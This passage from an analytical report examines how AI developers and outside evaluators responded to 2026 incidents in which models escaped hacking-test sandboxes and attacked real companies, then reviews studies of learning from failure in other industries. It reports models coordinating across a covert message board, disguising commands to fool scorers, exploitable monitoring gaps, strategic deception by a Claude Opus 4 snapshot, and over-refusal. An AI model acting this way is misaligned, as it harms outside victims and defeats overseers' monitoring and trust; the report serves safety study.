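Other relevant facts are also missing. Google hasn't said whether it noticed anything in May. If it did and didn't tell Irregular, it missed a chance to prevent Anthropic's breach in June. Irregular mentions telling only "affected" developers, so it's unclear whether it warned clients that had used the same environments without a known breach. A warning would have helped those clients most, because they could still have prevented a first breach. As of September 2, Anthropic hadn't answered Casar's question about whether anyone at either firm had seen odd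 network traffic before July 23.

### Which breaches could an earlier warning have prevented?

OpenAI's disclosure came too late to prevent any breach with a known date. Only Meta's breach could have happened afterwards, but that seems unlikely because Meta released the model in July and developers usually run such tests before release.

An earlier warning could have done much more. Suppose someone had noticed the January breach within a few weeks and told Irregular. The firm says the fault in Google's tests was the same one that affected the other developers, and in the summer it took only weeks to fix. A fix by March would have come before every other dated breach in Irregular's tests. Counting the undated breaches too, it could have protected up to seven organisations: three from Claude, three from Gemini and one from Meta's model. A warning after the April breach would have helped less,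 but could still have protected Google's three victims in May and Anthropic's in June.

OpenAI could also have warned other developers in late May that models were getting online from closed tests. If it had, and Anthropic had reacted as fast as it did in July, Anthropic would have stopped its hacking tests by about the start of June. That might have prevented the June breach, depending on the day it happened. The warning would probably have come too late for Google.

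The Hugging Face breach was different, because sealing Irregular's environments would not have fixed the flaws in OpenAI's package server. OpenAI's staff might have taken the June 27 alarm more seriously if they had known that Claude had attacked real companies, but they already knew that their own models were using the server to move around the network, and they let the test continue.

However, apparently nobody noticed the January breach until August. Outside information has to pass through five steps, and the first one failed because the information didn't exist yet. Rules requiring developers to share what they knew would not have helped. Better monitoring might have. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the developers hadn't been watching these tests in real time. The July disclosure did help with the first step, because it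 led Anthropic to look for information that nobody had.

The fault also lay with Irregular, a supplier that several developers shared. If a developer had noticed the first breach, telling Irregular would have been enough to stop the later ones, because Irregular could have fixed the environments for everyone without rivals needing to learn anything about each other.

### What the investigations gave other developers

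OpenAI's August 26 reports contain more information that other developers could use than its first announcement did. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these 198 may have no solution. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the models discussed on their improvised message board. So a developer can lower the risk by removing impossible tasks, or by training models to stop and say that a task can't be done.

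OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Another developer could easily test its own model this way, but it might then learn less about what the model can do at its most dangerous, which is the purpose of such a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says that staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm.

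OpenAI also gave three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, six days on its premises and access to more than a thousand transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 models that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Over 90% of the models active on the message board during the attack joined in. These findings give other developers a reason to watch for communication between models, because a test that looks safe with one model at a time may not be safe with thousands.

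They also found that about 7% of the transcripts they checked contained short passages where a model had disguised the command it ran. The models were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, but such disguises could also mislead a developer that searches old transcripts for break-ins, as Anthropic did. Developers could check transcripts against network logs kept out of the model's reach. One of Casar's unanswered questions to Anthropic was whether anyone had collected such logs.

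Other developers should bear in mind that the investigation mostly covered July 7 to 13, so it left out the ignored warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The security advisers IANS add in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that OpenAI's report doesn't settle which standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

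In the one well-documented case of a rival using this material, Anthropic simulated the Hugging Face attack and thanked OpenAI for publishing the details. By September it had a set of tests based on its own and other companies' breaches. Another possible case is Anthropic's rule that outside testers should confirm that a task is solvable, which it published five days after OpenAI's findings about impossible tasks. But Claude, too, had gone after real companies when it couldn't reach its intended target, so Anthropic could have come up with the rule on its own. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have described any use of the reports, and no developer is on record as delaying or withholding a model because of them.

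### Information or pressure?

Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and the two-day gap makes this credible. It is less certain whether Anthropic was responding to the information in the disclosure or to the pressure it created. The disclosure told Anthropic about a kind of failure, but it also made escaped AI models a major news story. Hugging Face had shown that victims could detect an attack by such a model. If another victim had traced an attack to Claude, Anthropic would have looked much worse for not having checked, and it might have faced legal claims.

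Political pressure can't explain why the review started, because the pressure came later. Casar first wrote to Anthropic on August 10, and Blunt Rochester's Senate office (2026) wrote to Meta the same month, calling for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations. The pressure could explain some of what Anthropic announced on August 31. Anthropic may also have been following the example of OpenAI, the first leading developer to reveal a pause in training; Anthropic was the second (Nolan, 2026). But Anthropic hasn't said what day its pause began, so there's no way to tell whether it was imitating OpenAI.

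Google was exposed to the same publicity, but pressure from other companies' disclosures wasn't enough to make it disclose. It knew by late July at the latest that its model had broken into three companies, and it said nothing in public for at least seven weeks, until a newspaper found out. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, told Eastern Eye that Google had informed the three companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing (*How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, 2026). If Google did so before journalists started asking, then private information changed its practice without help from publicity, but Google hasn't given the date.

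Anthropic's changes to its sandboxes also look more like a response to information than to pressure. Critics were asking about the breaches that had happened, and a stronger sandbox would not have prevented any of Anthropic's. A company concerned only with its reputation would have had little reason to start with its sandboxes, although it might have expected blame if Claude did the same thing next.

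If Anthropic acted because of the information, a confidential warning from OpenAI would have worked about as well as a public one, and developers could privately share much more without embarrassing themselves. If it acted because it feared exposure, it might have ignored a confidential warning. The evidence fits a mixture of the two, in which information determined where Anthropic looked, and publicity affected how quickly it looked and how much it published.

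### Did breaches become rarer?

Finding old breaches helps the victims, who can change their passwords and repair their systems, but it doesn't show that there were fewer new ones. One kind should now be rarer, because Irregular has closed the connections that its clients' models had used. Anthropic's newer models also behave somewhat better. In the company's simulations, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, far less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that changes in its training explain part of the improvement, and it was already working on its training environments in the spring, so OpenAI's disclosure can't explain much of it.

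Breaches like OpenAI's, in which models find their own way out of the test environment, may be harder to prevent. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't stop such breaches as models become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). The same problem could appear outside tests. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who points out that personal AI agents in ordinary use share email, Slack and documents, much as OpenAI's models shared a package server. A developer whose only lesson from the July incident was to seal its test environments would not be ready for this.

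A few months without reported breaches wouldn't show that the tests had become safer either. The known breaches in Irregular's tests took between about one and seven months to come to light, so some from the autumn of 2026 might not surface until the following spring. Better monitoring should shorten the delay, but it would also catch incidents that developers used to miss, so the count could rise even as the tests became safer. To show an improvement, a developer would have to run the same search on transcripts from before and after its changes, and publish the number of breaches alongside the number of runs. No developer appears to have done so yet.

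## What have outside evaluators changed in release and safeguard decisions?

Outside evaluators ought to influence a developer's decisions more than a rival's disclosure does. They test the developer's own model, so the developer doesn't have to guess whether a finding applies to it, and if they test before release, the developer can still change its plans. Evaluators have clearly led developers to repair safeguards. It is much harder to find a release that a developer delayed or restricted because of an evaluator's findings.

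### Safeguards that developers repaired

In 2025 two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and attacked the released version that July. It found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker take over the user's session, and its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day, the quickest repair on record.

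The product was already public by then, so early access had not caught the flaws before release. CAISI also thought at first that the flaws were useless to an attacker, and changed its mind only after further analysis. An evaluator with only a few days to work might have stopped at the first conclusion.

From May 2025 until GPT-5 came out in August, the UK institute worked on a different safeguard, the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so that the institute could test the others separately. The two teams met about once a week. When the institute found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and the institute tried again.

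The institute's testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product, in how OpenAI enforced its policies, or in the training of its classifiers. OpenAI says the institute ultimately considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks (methods that work across a wide range of harmful requests), but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many alarms. This is better evidence of improvement than a list of patches, because the same experts kept attacking the system after OpenAI repaired it. However, OpenAI ran three other testing campaigns on these safeguards, with more than 5,000 hours of testing, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the institute.

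Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of the classifiers that guard its models against jailbreaks. It also gave them unprotected models, records of known weaknesses and live access to the classifiers' scores. The two bodies tested the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both before and after deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several kinds of weakness that they found. Anthropic patched some of these. It redesigned the safeguard in response to one jailbreak, which had revealed a class of attacks that a patch would have left open. Anthropic doesn't say how long the repairs took.

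In 2026, evaluators also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, in an exercise published in March. METR and Redwood Research then each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The two researchers found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

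OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches when they published a summary on October 22. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring during the exercise, so it might have closed some of the gaps anyway. Still, OpenAI badly needed this safeguard to work, because its models had broken into Hugging Face, as the company admitted on the day the review began.

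### Apollo's advice not to deploy Claude Opus 4

The clearest advice against a release came from Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers and was a non-profit at the time. Anthropic hired it to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a version saved partway through training. Anthropic quotes Apollo's summary at length in the model's system card, a document that sets out test results. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. It didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised Anthropic not to deploy it inside or outside the company.

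Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after more training. In a narrow sense it followed Apollo's advice not to release the version Apollo had tested, but it probably wouldn't have released that version anyway. Anthropic says that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen, and that the main cause of the behaviour was a tendency to obey harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Early versions, for example, would readily help plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic largely fixed this over several rounds of training, and in the process restored a set of training data that it had accidentally left out.

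Anthropic doesn't say when it received Apollo's advice or whether the advice changed the schedule, so the advice may have added urgency or had no effect.

Anthropic also had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It judged from its own runs of similar scenarios that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. It gave some fair reasons for caution about Apollo's earlier results, including that most of the tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and some used obviously made-up company names. These are reasons to distrust the absolute rate of deception, but they matter less for a comparison between two versions of the same model. Anthropic itself called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning. If Apollo had rerun the same tests on the final model, the results could have shown whether the increase had gone away.

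METR later did a more thorough outside review. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts of its report arguing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) in October, five months after the release of Claude Opus 4.

### Findings with no visible effect

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, apparently a first for two leading developers. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, through an API and with some filters relaxed. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) write in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that this might help because there are too many ways to design such tests for any single team to explore them all.

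Anthropic's team found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to cooperate with harmful requests, often without a pretext. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini, and that they refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy.

These findings don't seem to have changed any decision. The models were already public, so the exercise could only have led a company to restrict or withdraw them, and neither company is known to have done so in response. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities. It launched GPT-5 in August with better resistance to misuse, but attributed the improvement partly to its own new training method. The exercise is more likely to have helped later testing. OpenAI noted that Anthropic had run some unusual tests, such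 as checking whether a model would report wrongdoing by its users, and Bowman and colleagues say the exercise helped Anthropic improve its tools.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show another way criticism can leave a decision unchanged. In these reports, Anthropic argues that the risk from its current models is acceptable. For its review of the report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received non-public evidence and used its own measurements of the model. Anthropic sent a revised version of the report on March 3, 20 days after the original, and METR expected the public version to be updated to match.

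METR was more critical of another report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. In its review of May 2026, METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

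Anthropic was expected to revise this report too, but METR still held in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR responded similarly to Anthropic's August report, questioning the method but agreeing that the risk was low.

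A developer has little reason to change a release when its reviewer criticises the argument for it but accepts the conclusion. It does have a reason to improve its evidence. In February, Anthropic released a model based on an argument that its reviewer found inadequate, and it was partly luck that later evidence supported the conclusion.

In early 2026, METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The companies gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier work. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (roughly, agents running without the company's permission), but couldn't yet make them hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

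Models from all four companies later turned out to have broken into other organisations during hacking tests. METR hadn't predicted this because it was assessing the companies' internal agents, not an outside firm's test environments. Its warning was still a reason to check what those agents could access, but none of the four companies appears to have announced a change in response.

The UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra came closer to a release decision. The institute tested the model before release with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, and the results can't show how often the filters would have stopped them.

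OpenAI restricted Astra's release. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities, because OpenAI had judged that it crossed the "Critical" threshold in the company's safety framework. The institute's findings may have contributed to this judgement, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have said so. The institute published them on September 28, more than three weeks after the rollout began.

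### Why repairs are more common than delays

| Evaluator and system | Access | Finding | Developer's response | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent | Early access, then the released product | Two vulnerabilities | Repaired both | One business day |
| UK institute, OpenAI's biological safeguards | Prototypes, less guarded models, monitors' reasoning | Over a dozen reports of weaknesses | Repaired products, enforcement and classifiers | Roughly weekly rounds |
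| CAISI and UK institute, Anthropic's classifiers | Early versions, unprotected models, live scores | Several kinds of weakness | Patches and one redesign | Not public |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documents, some staff | Several vulnerabilities | Says it repaired its production safeguards | By October 22, within about ten weeks of the exercise |
| METR, Anthropic's monitoring | Three weeks' work on part of the system | Several vulnerabilities | Not established | Not established |
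| Apollo, Claude Opus 4 | An early snapshot | Frequent deception; advice not to deploy | Further training, then release | Not public |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, each other's models | Public models, some filters relaxed | Weaknesses in both companies' models | No decision credited to it | – |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6 risk reports | Non-public evidence | Inadequate evidence in the research report | Revised text of the sabotage report | 20 days |
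| METR, agents at four developers | Non-public information | Small rogue deployments plausible | No decision credited to it | – |
| UK institute, GPT-6 Astra | Pre-release model, hacking filters off | Attacks outside the assignment | No decision credited to it | – |

Four of these cases led to repairs. None clearly led to a delayed or restricted release, although Apollo's advice may have done so. The list is short and far from complete, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

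Part of the explanation is that delaying a release is usually more disruptive than fixing a flaw. As in the earlier release example, the same warning can justify a minor precaution but not a disruptive one. A developer that can fix a flaw in a day will do so on fairly weak evidence, but may need much stronger evidence to postpone a launch. If the fix works, it also removes the reason for a delay. Developers that respond sensibly to what they learn could therefore make many repairs and never delay a release.

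Some of these findings had no quick fix. A jailbreak gives engineers something specific to work on, but Apollo's finding was about the model's general behaviour, and Anthropic could only know whether more training had dealt with it by testing again. The UK institute's finding about Astra was similar. With problems like these, a developer can easily release the model anyway, assuming its other safeguards will cope.

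The way evaluators' work is set up also makes repairs more likely than delays. OpenAI says it deliberately didn't tie the UK institute's work on biological safeguards to any one launch, so that it could keep improving the safeguards. This probably made the testing better, since the institute had months to learn the system, but it also meant that no launch had to wait for the institute's approval. METR reviewed the risk reports on Claude Opus 4.6 when customers were already using the model, so its review couldn't delay the release.

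Finally, developers have more reason to publicise repairs than delays. A company that fixes a flaw in a day looks competent, while one that postpones a model because an outsider objected reveals both a safety problem and a missed deadline. Some delays may never have been made public, so repairs probably outnumber delays by less than the published record suggests.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

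In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model didn't reliably stay within what it had permission to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the kind of decision missing from the table, but OpenAI based it on its own tests.

Internal testers have some advantages over outside evaluators. They can test a model throughout training, they can repeat a test whenever the model changes, and they work for the people who make release and safeguard decisions. Apollo had one snapshot of Claude Opus 4, whereas OpenAI's staff could presumably keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra until they were sure there was a problem.

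But outside information may have had some influence here too. The fault was very similar to the one the UK institute found in GPT-6 Astra, which attacked targets outside its assignment. The institute published its result the same day The Wall Street Journal reported the shelving, but it had tested Astra before release and may well have told OpenAI weeks earlier. OpenAI had also spent the summer dealing with the Hugging Face breach, which made any test result, whoever ran the test, much more alarming if it showed a model exceeding its permissions.

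The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release over a safety finding, so cost alone is a weaker explanation for the lack of a similar case involving an outside evaluator. It doesn't prove that developers trust their own tests more than other people's. The decision became public through a newspaper, which fits the suspicion that developers don't announce delays.

### What the published cases leave out

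Nearly everything known about the 2025 repairs comes from the companies that made them. NIST, the US government standards agency that houses CAISI, says the work led to concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the details, as does UK AISI. The evaluators clearly endorse these accounts, which is some evidence that they are accurate, but they haven't published separate measurements of how much safer the systems became.

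The contracts also limit what evaluators can say. After the monitoring exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA reports that OpenAI could remove sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal what it had removed. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may also soften its advice, though METR's blunt reviews of Anthropic's evidence suggest that this doesn't always happen.

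Evaluators are also limited by time. With only a few days or weeks, they will miss things that a longer search would find, so a rushed evaluation that finds no problems is weak evidence of safety. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

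The hardest part of judging an evaluator's influence is that nobody sees the decision the developer would have made without it. OpenAI described the two vulnerabilities CAISI found as new, so it probably wouldn't have fixed them that week on its own. The developers said that Apollo's advice and the findings of the cross-testing exercise largely matched what they already knew. That may be true, or it may be what a company prefers to say when an outsider finds a fault. A developer could show whether an evaluator's report changed its decision by writing down its plan before opening the report and publishing both afterwards, but none seems to have tried this.

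### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. This could remove several of the limits described above, because an evaluator who stays at the company can follow a model through training and ask staff why they made a decision.

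The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

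In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block what METR publishes. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are much better than the ones METR and Redwood had at OpenAI in the summer.

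Six people is still a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell says large banks get teams of resident examiners.

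The agreements OpenAI signed with its four evaluators on November 16 cover some important questions. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will help monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, by analysing what happens inside the models.

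However, this access falls well short of an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo meets and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently dismissed, said he had watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

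The agreements give the evaluators' independence some protection. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so the terms may improve.

It is too early to say whether embedded evaluators will change releases, but another METR investigation, separate from the embedding programme and begun before it, gives an idea of what deep access can uncover. For 11 weeks METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal data, interviews and test scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

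In May, METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. By November, METR had evidence that something like this was happening. Anthropic couldn't have known all of this in February, because some of the evidence came from models it finished training between July and October, but METR had identified the gap in the argument before it had that evidence.

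The finding could affect Anthropic's obligations. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his promise of a report on where the company stands against the framework, along with new safety and security measures. If Anthropic accepts Cotra's reading and adds safeguards as a result, this would be a clearer example than any in the table of an outside finding triggering a developer's own rules.

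None of the first four assessments at OpenAI will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, thezvi points out. Transluce will spend about six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan a longer assessment in early 2027. OpenAI plans to tell Transluce how test results inform its release decisions, information that is missing from almost every case so far.

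## Have companies in other industries learned from each other's failures?

AI developers haven't been disclosing failures for long enough to show whether disclosure makes accidents rarer. Older industries have decades of accident records, and Kolt and colleagues cited aviation and healthcare in support of their proposal. These records suggest that organisations can learn from each other's failures, especially when they have a lot in common. But researchers rarely observe this learning directly and usually have to infer it from a falling accident rate, which can have many other causes.

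### Airlines and railways

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied the 1,346 accidents and serious incidents that 310 US airlines had between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years. They checked whether airlines with more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and incidents, after allowing for differences such as size, age and number of past events.

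Airlines whose events had more varied causes tended to have lower event rates. The average was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within single events was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about a fifth of the average. The same increase in variety across all of an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer, or about two-fifths.

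One airline executive gave an example of how this might work. A pilot had an accident after deciding to take off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew caused another by forgetting to replace covers on the engines. The airline realised that the pilot and the crew had both been in a hurry because the company put so much emphasis on leaving on time. If only one of these accidents had happened, it would have been easier to blame the people involved.

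Haunschild and Sullivan's study is mostly evidence that airlines learn from their own failures. It measured other airlines' experience only by the total miles the industry had flown. This total rises every year while technology improves and regulation changes, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of those changes. Even so, it predicted fewer events only for airlines that flew many types of aircraft. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that these airlines may face more pressure from regulators, or be more likely to have departments that analyse industry data. If the second explanation is right, sending every AI developer the same incident report would mostly help the ones with staff to study it.

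*Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) looked more directly at learning from others, using the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was close to the level it aimed for, it learned mostly from its own operations and accidents. When its rate moved away from that level, it learned less from its own experience and more from other railroads'. Perhaps managers only look elsewhere when their own methods stop producing the results they expect. Anthropic's search in July 2026 doesn't fit this pattern well, because it started before the company knew it had a problem. Accident costs are also a noisy measure, since one chemical spill can cost more than many minor collisions.

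*My Accident or Yours?*, a later study of the railroad industry by Dahlin and Baum, distinguishes three ways a railroad can learn from others' accidents: copying another railroad's response, adopting an outside investigator's recommendations, and following new rules based on patterns across many accidents. Dahlin and Baum emphasise the importance of third parties in learning from others. In AI, Anthropic came close to copying when it strengthened its sandboxes after OpenAI's models escaped from theirs.

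### Banks, rockets and surgeons

Banks seem to learn from other banks' troubles. *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others* (Kim and Miner, 2007) found that failures and near-failures among banks and thrifts (savings institutions) helped other US banks survive, and that local cases helped more. A local bank may be easier to observe, and its mistakes are more likely to be relevant because it lends to similar customers.

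The effect of failures may not come from learning, because a bank's survival prospects improve when a local competitor closes, even if the bank learns nothing. Near-failures are better evidence of learning, because the competitor stays in business. They are also the hardest kind of event for AI developers to find out about.

The best-known study of rocket launches mainly concerns an organisation's own failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, Madsen and Desai (2010) examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. They learned more from failures than from successes, and the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) adds that they retained what they learned from failure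 for longer. But about one launch in eleven failed, so these organisations had far more practice at learning from failure than a nuclear plant or an AI developer gets from serious accidents.

Research on heart surgeons found almost the reverse. Surgeons did worse after their own patients had died and better after their colleagues' patients had died. The study covered 6,516 bypass operations by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts between 1999 and 2009 that used a then-new technique that doesn't require stopping the heart. A one-standard-deviation increase in a surgeon's own failures was associated with results about 76% worse, while the same increase in failures by other surgeons at the hospital was associated with results 37.5% better.

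The researchers suggest that people tend to blame their own failures on bad luck and other people's on mistakes, so they put more effort into understanding other people's failures. This is only a possible explanation, because the researchers didn't observe how the surgeons reasoned. The effect of colleagues' failures was also not statistically significant by the usual standard. About 3% of patients died, or fewer than three per surgeon on average.

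Failures at other hospitals had no detectable effect on a surgeon's results. Surgeons in the same hospital can discuss a death, or at least hear about it, while a surgeon across town may never know that it happened. The researchers included this result only as a check, but it is the most relevant one for AI because a rival AI company is more like another hospital than like a colleague in the same hospital.

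### How random numbers can look like learning

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* found a serious flaw in a standard method for studies like these. Researchers often count an organisation's successes and failures so far and test how well each count predicts the next failure. When this method was applied to random data, in which nobody could have learned anything, it usually produced strong evidence of learning from failure.

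To see why, suppose a company's launches fail at random, about once in every hundred. Between failures, its count of past failures stays the same while its count of successes rises. Each failure therefore comes when the count of successes is at its highest for that stretch, which makes successes appear to raise the risk of failure. But the overall failure rate isn't rising, so the calculation can only fit the data if past failures appear to lower that risk. Running totals like these also invalidate the usual tests of statistical significance, which makes the false result look reliable.

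The same paper tried the method on US liver transplants. Randomly generated deaths made transplant centres appear to learn from failure twice as much as real deaths did. A better method, which looked only at the previous operation, showed no sign of learning. If a patient died within a day, the next patient at that centre was about 0.74 percentage points more likely to die within a day as well, when the average risk was a little over 1%. The estimate is imprecise, and a cause that affected both patients, such as a problem with staff or equipment, could explain the increase.

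The flaw casts more doubt on some of the earlier studies than on others. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the studies of launches, railways, airlines and heart surgeons as using similar methods, but cautions that their results could still be right. The launch study is the most doubtful, because it found what the flawed method tends to produce. Haunschild and Sullivan counted events over three years instead of using a running total, which probably reduces the problem. In the surgeon study, the flaw would have made surgeons' own failures look helpful, but the researchers found the opposite. The flaw should also matter less for what surgeons learned from colleagues, because one surgeon's failure doesn't end another's run of successes.

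Even with perfect statistics, organisations can draw the wrong lesson from what happened. *Opportunity, Motivation, and Ability to Learn from Failures and Errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018), a review of this research, points out that a bad process sometimes leads to a good outcome and a good process to a bad one. For example, an AI developer could run a hacking test on a machine with an open internet connection, and nothing would go wrong if the model never tried to go online. A record of that test would look like evidence that the setup was safe. Such cases reduce the opportunity to learn, and sharing results without saying how the tests were run would mislead other developers in the same way.

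These studies have conflicting results on whether organisations learn from their own failures. This may be partly because some studied individuals and others studied organisations, and a hospital could improve after a death even if the surgeon responsible doesn't. The evidence on learning from others is more consistent, though there is less of it. Banks learned more from local banks, and surgeons learned only from colleagues in the same hospital. This fits the earlier calculation for rare failures, in which a developer should give more weight to another developer's experience the more alike the two are.

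### The warning from Davis-Besse

Unlike accident rates, case studies can show what happened to a particular warning. The most famous example is from nuclear power. On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost part of the water supply that carried heat away from its reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let it out. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping.

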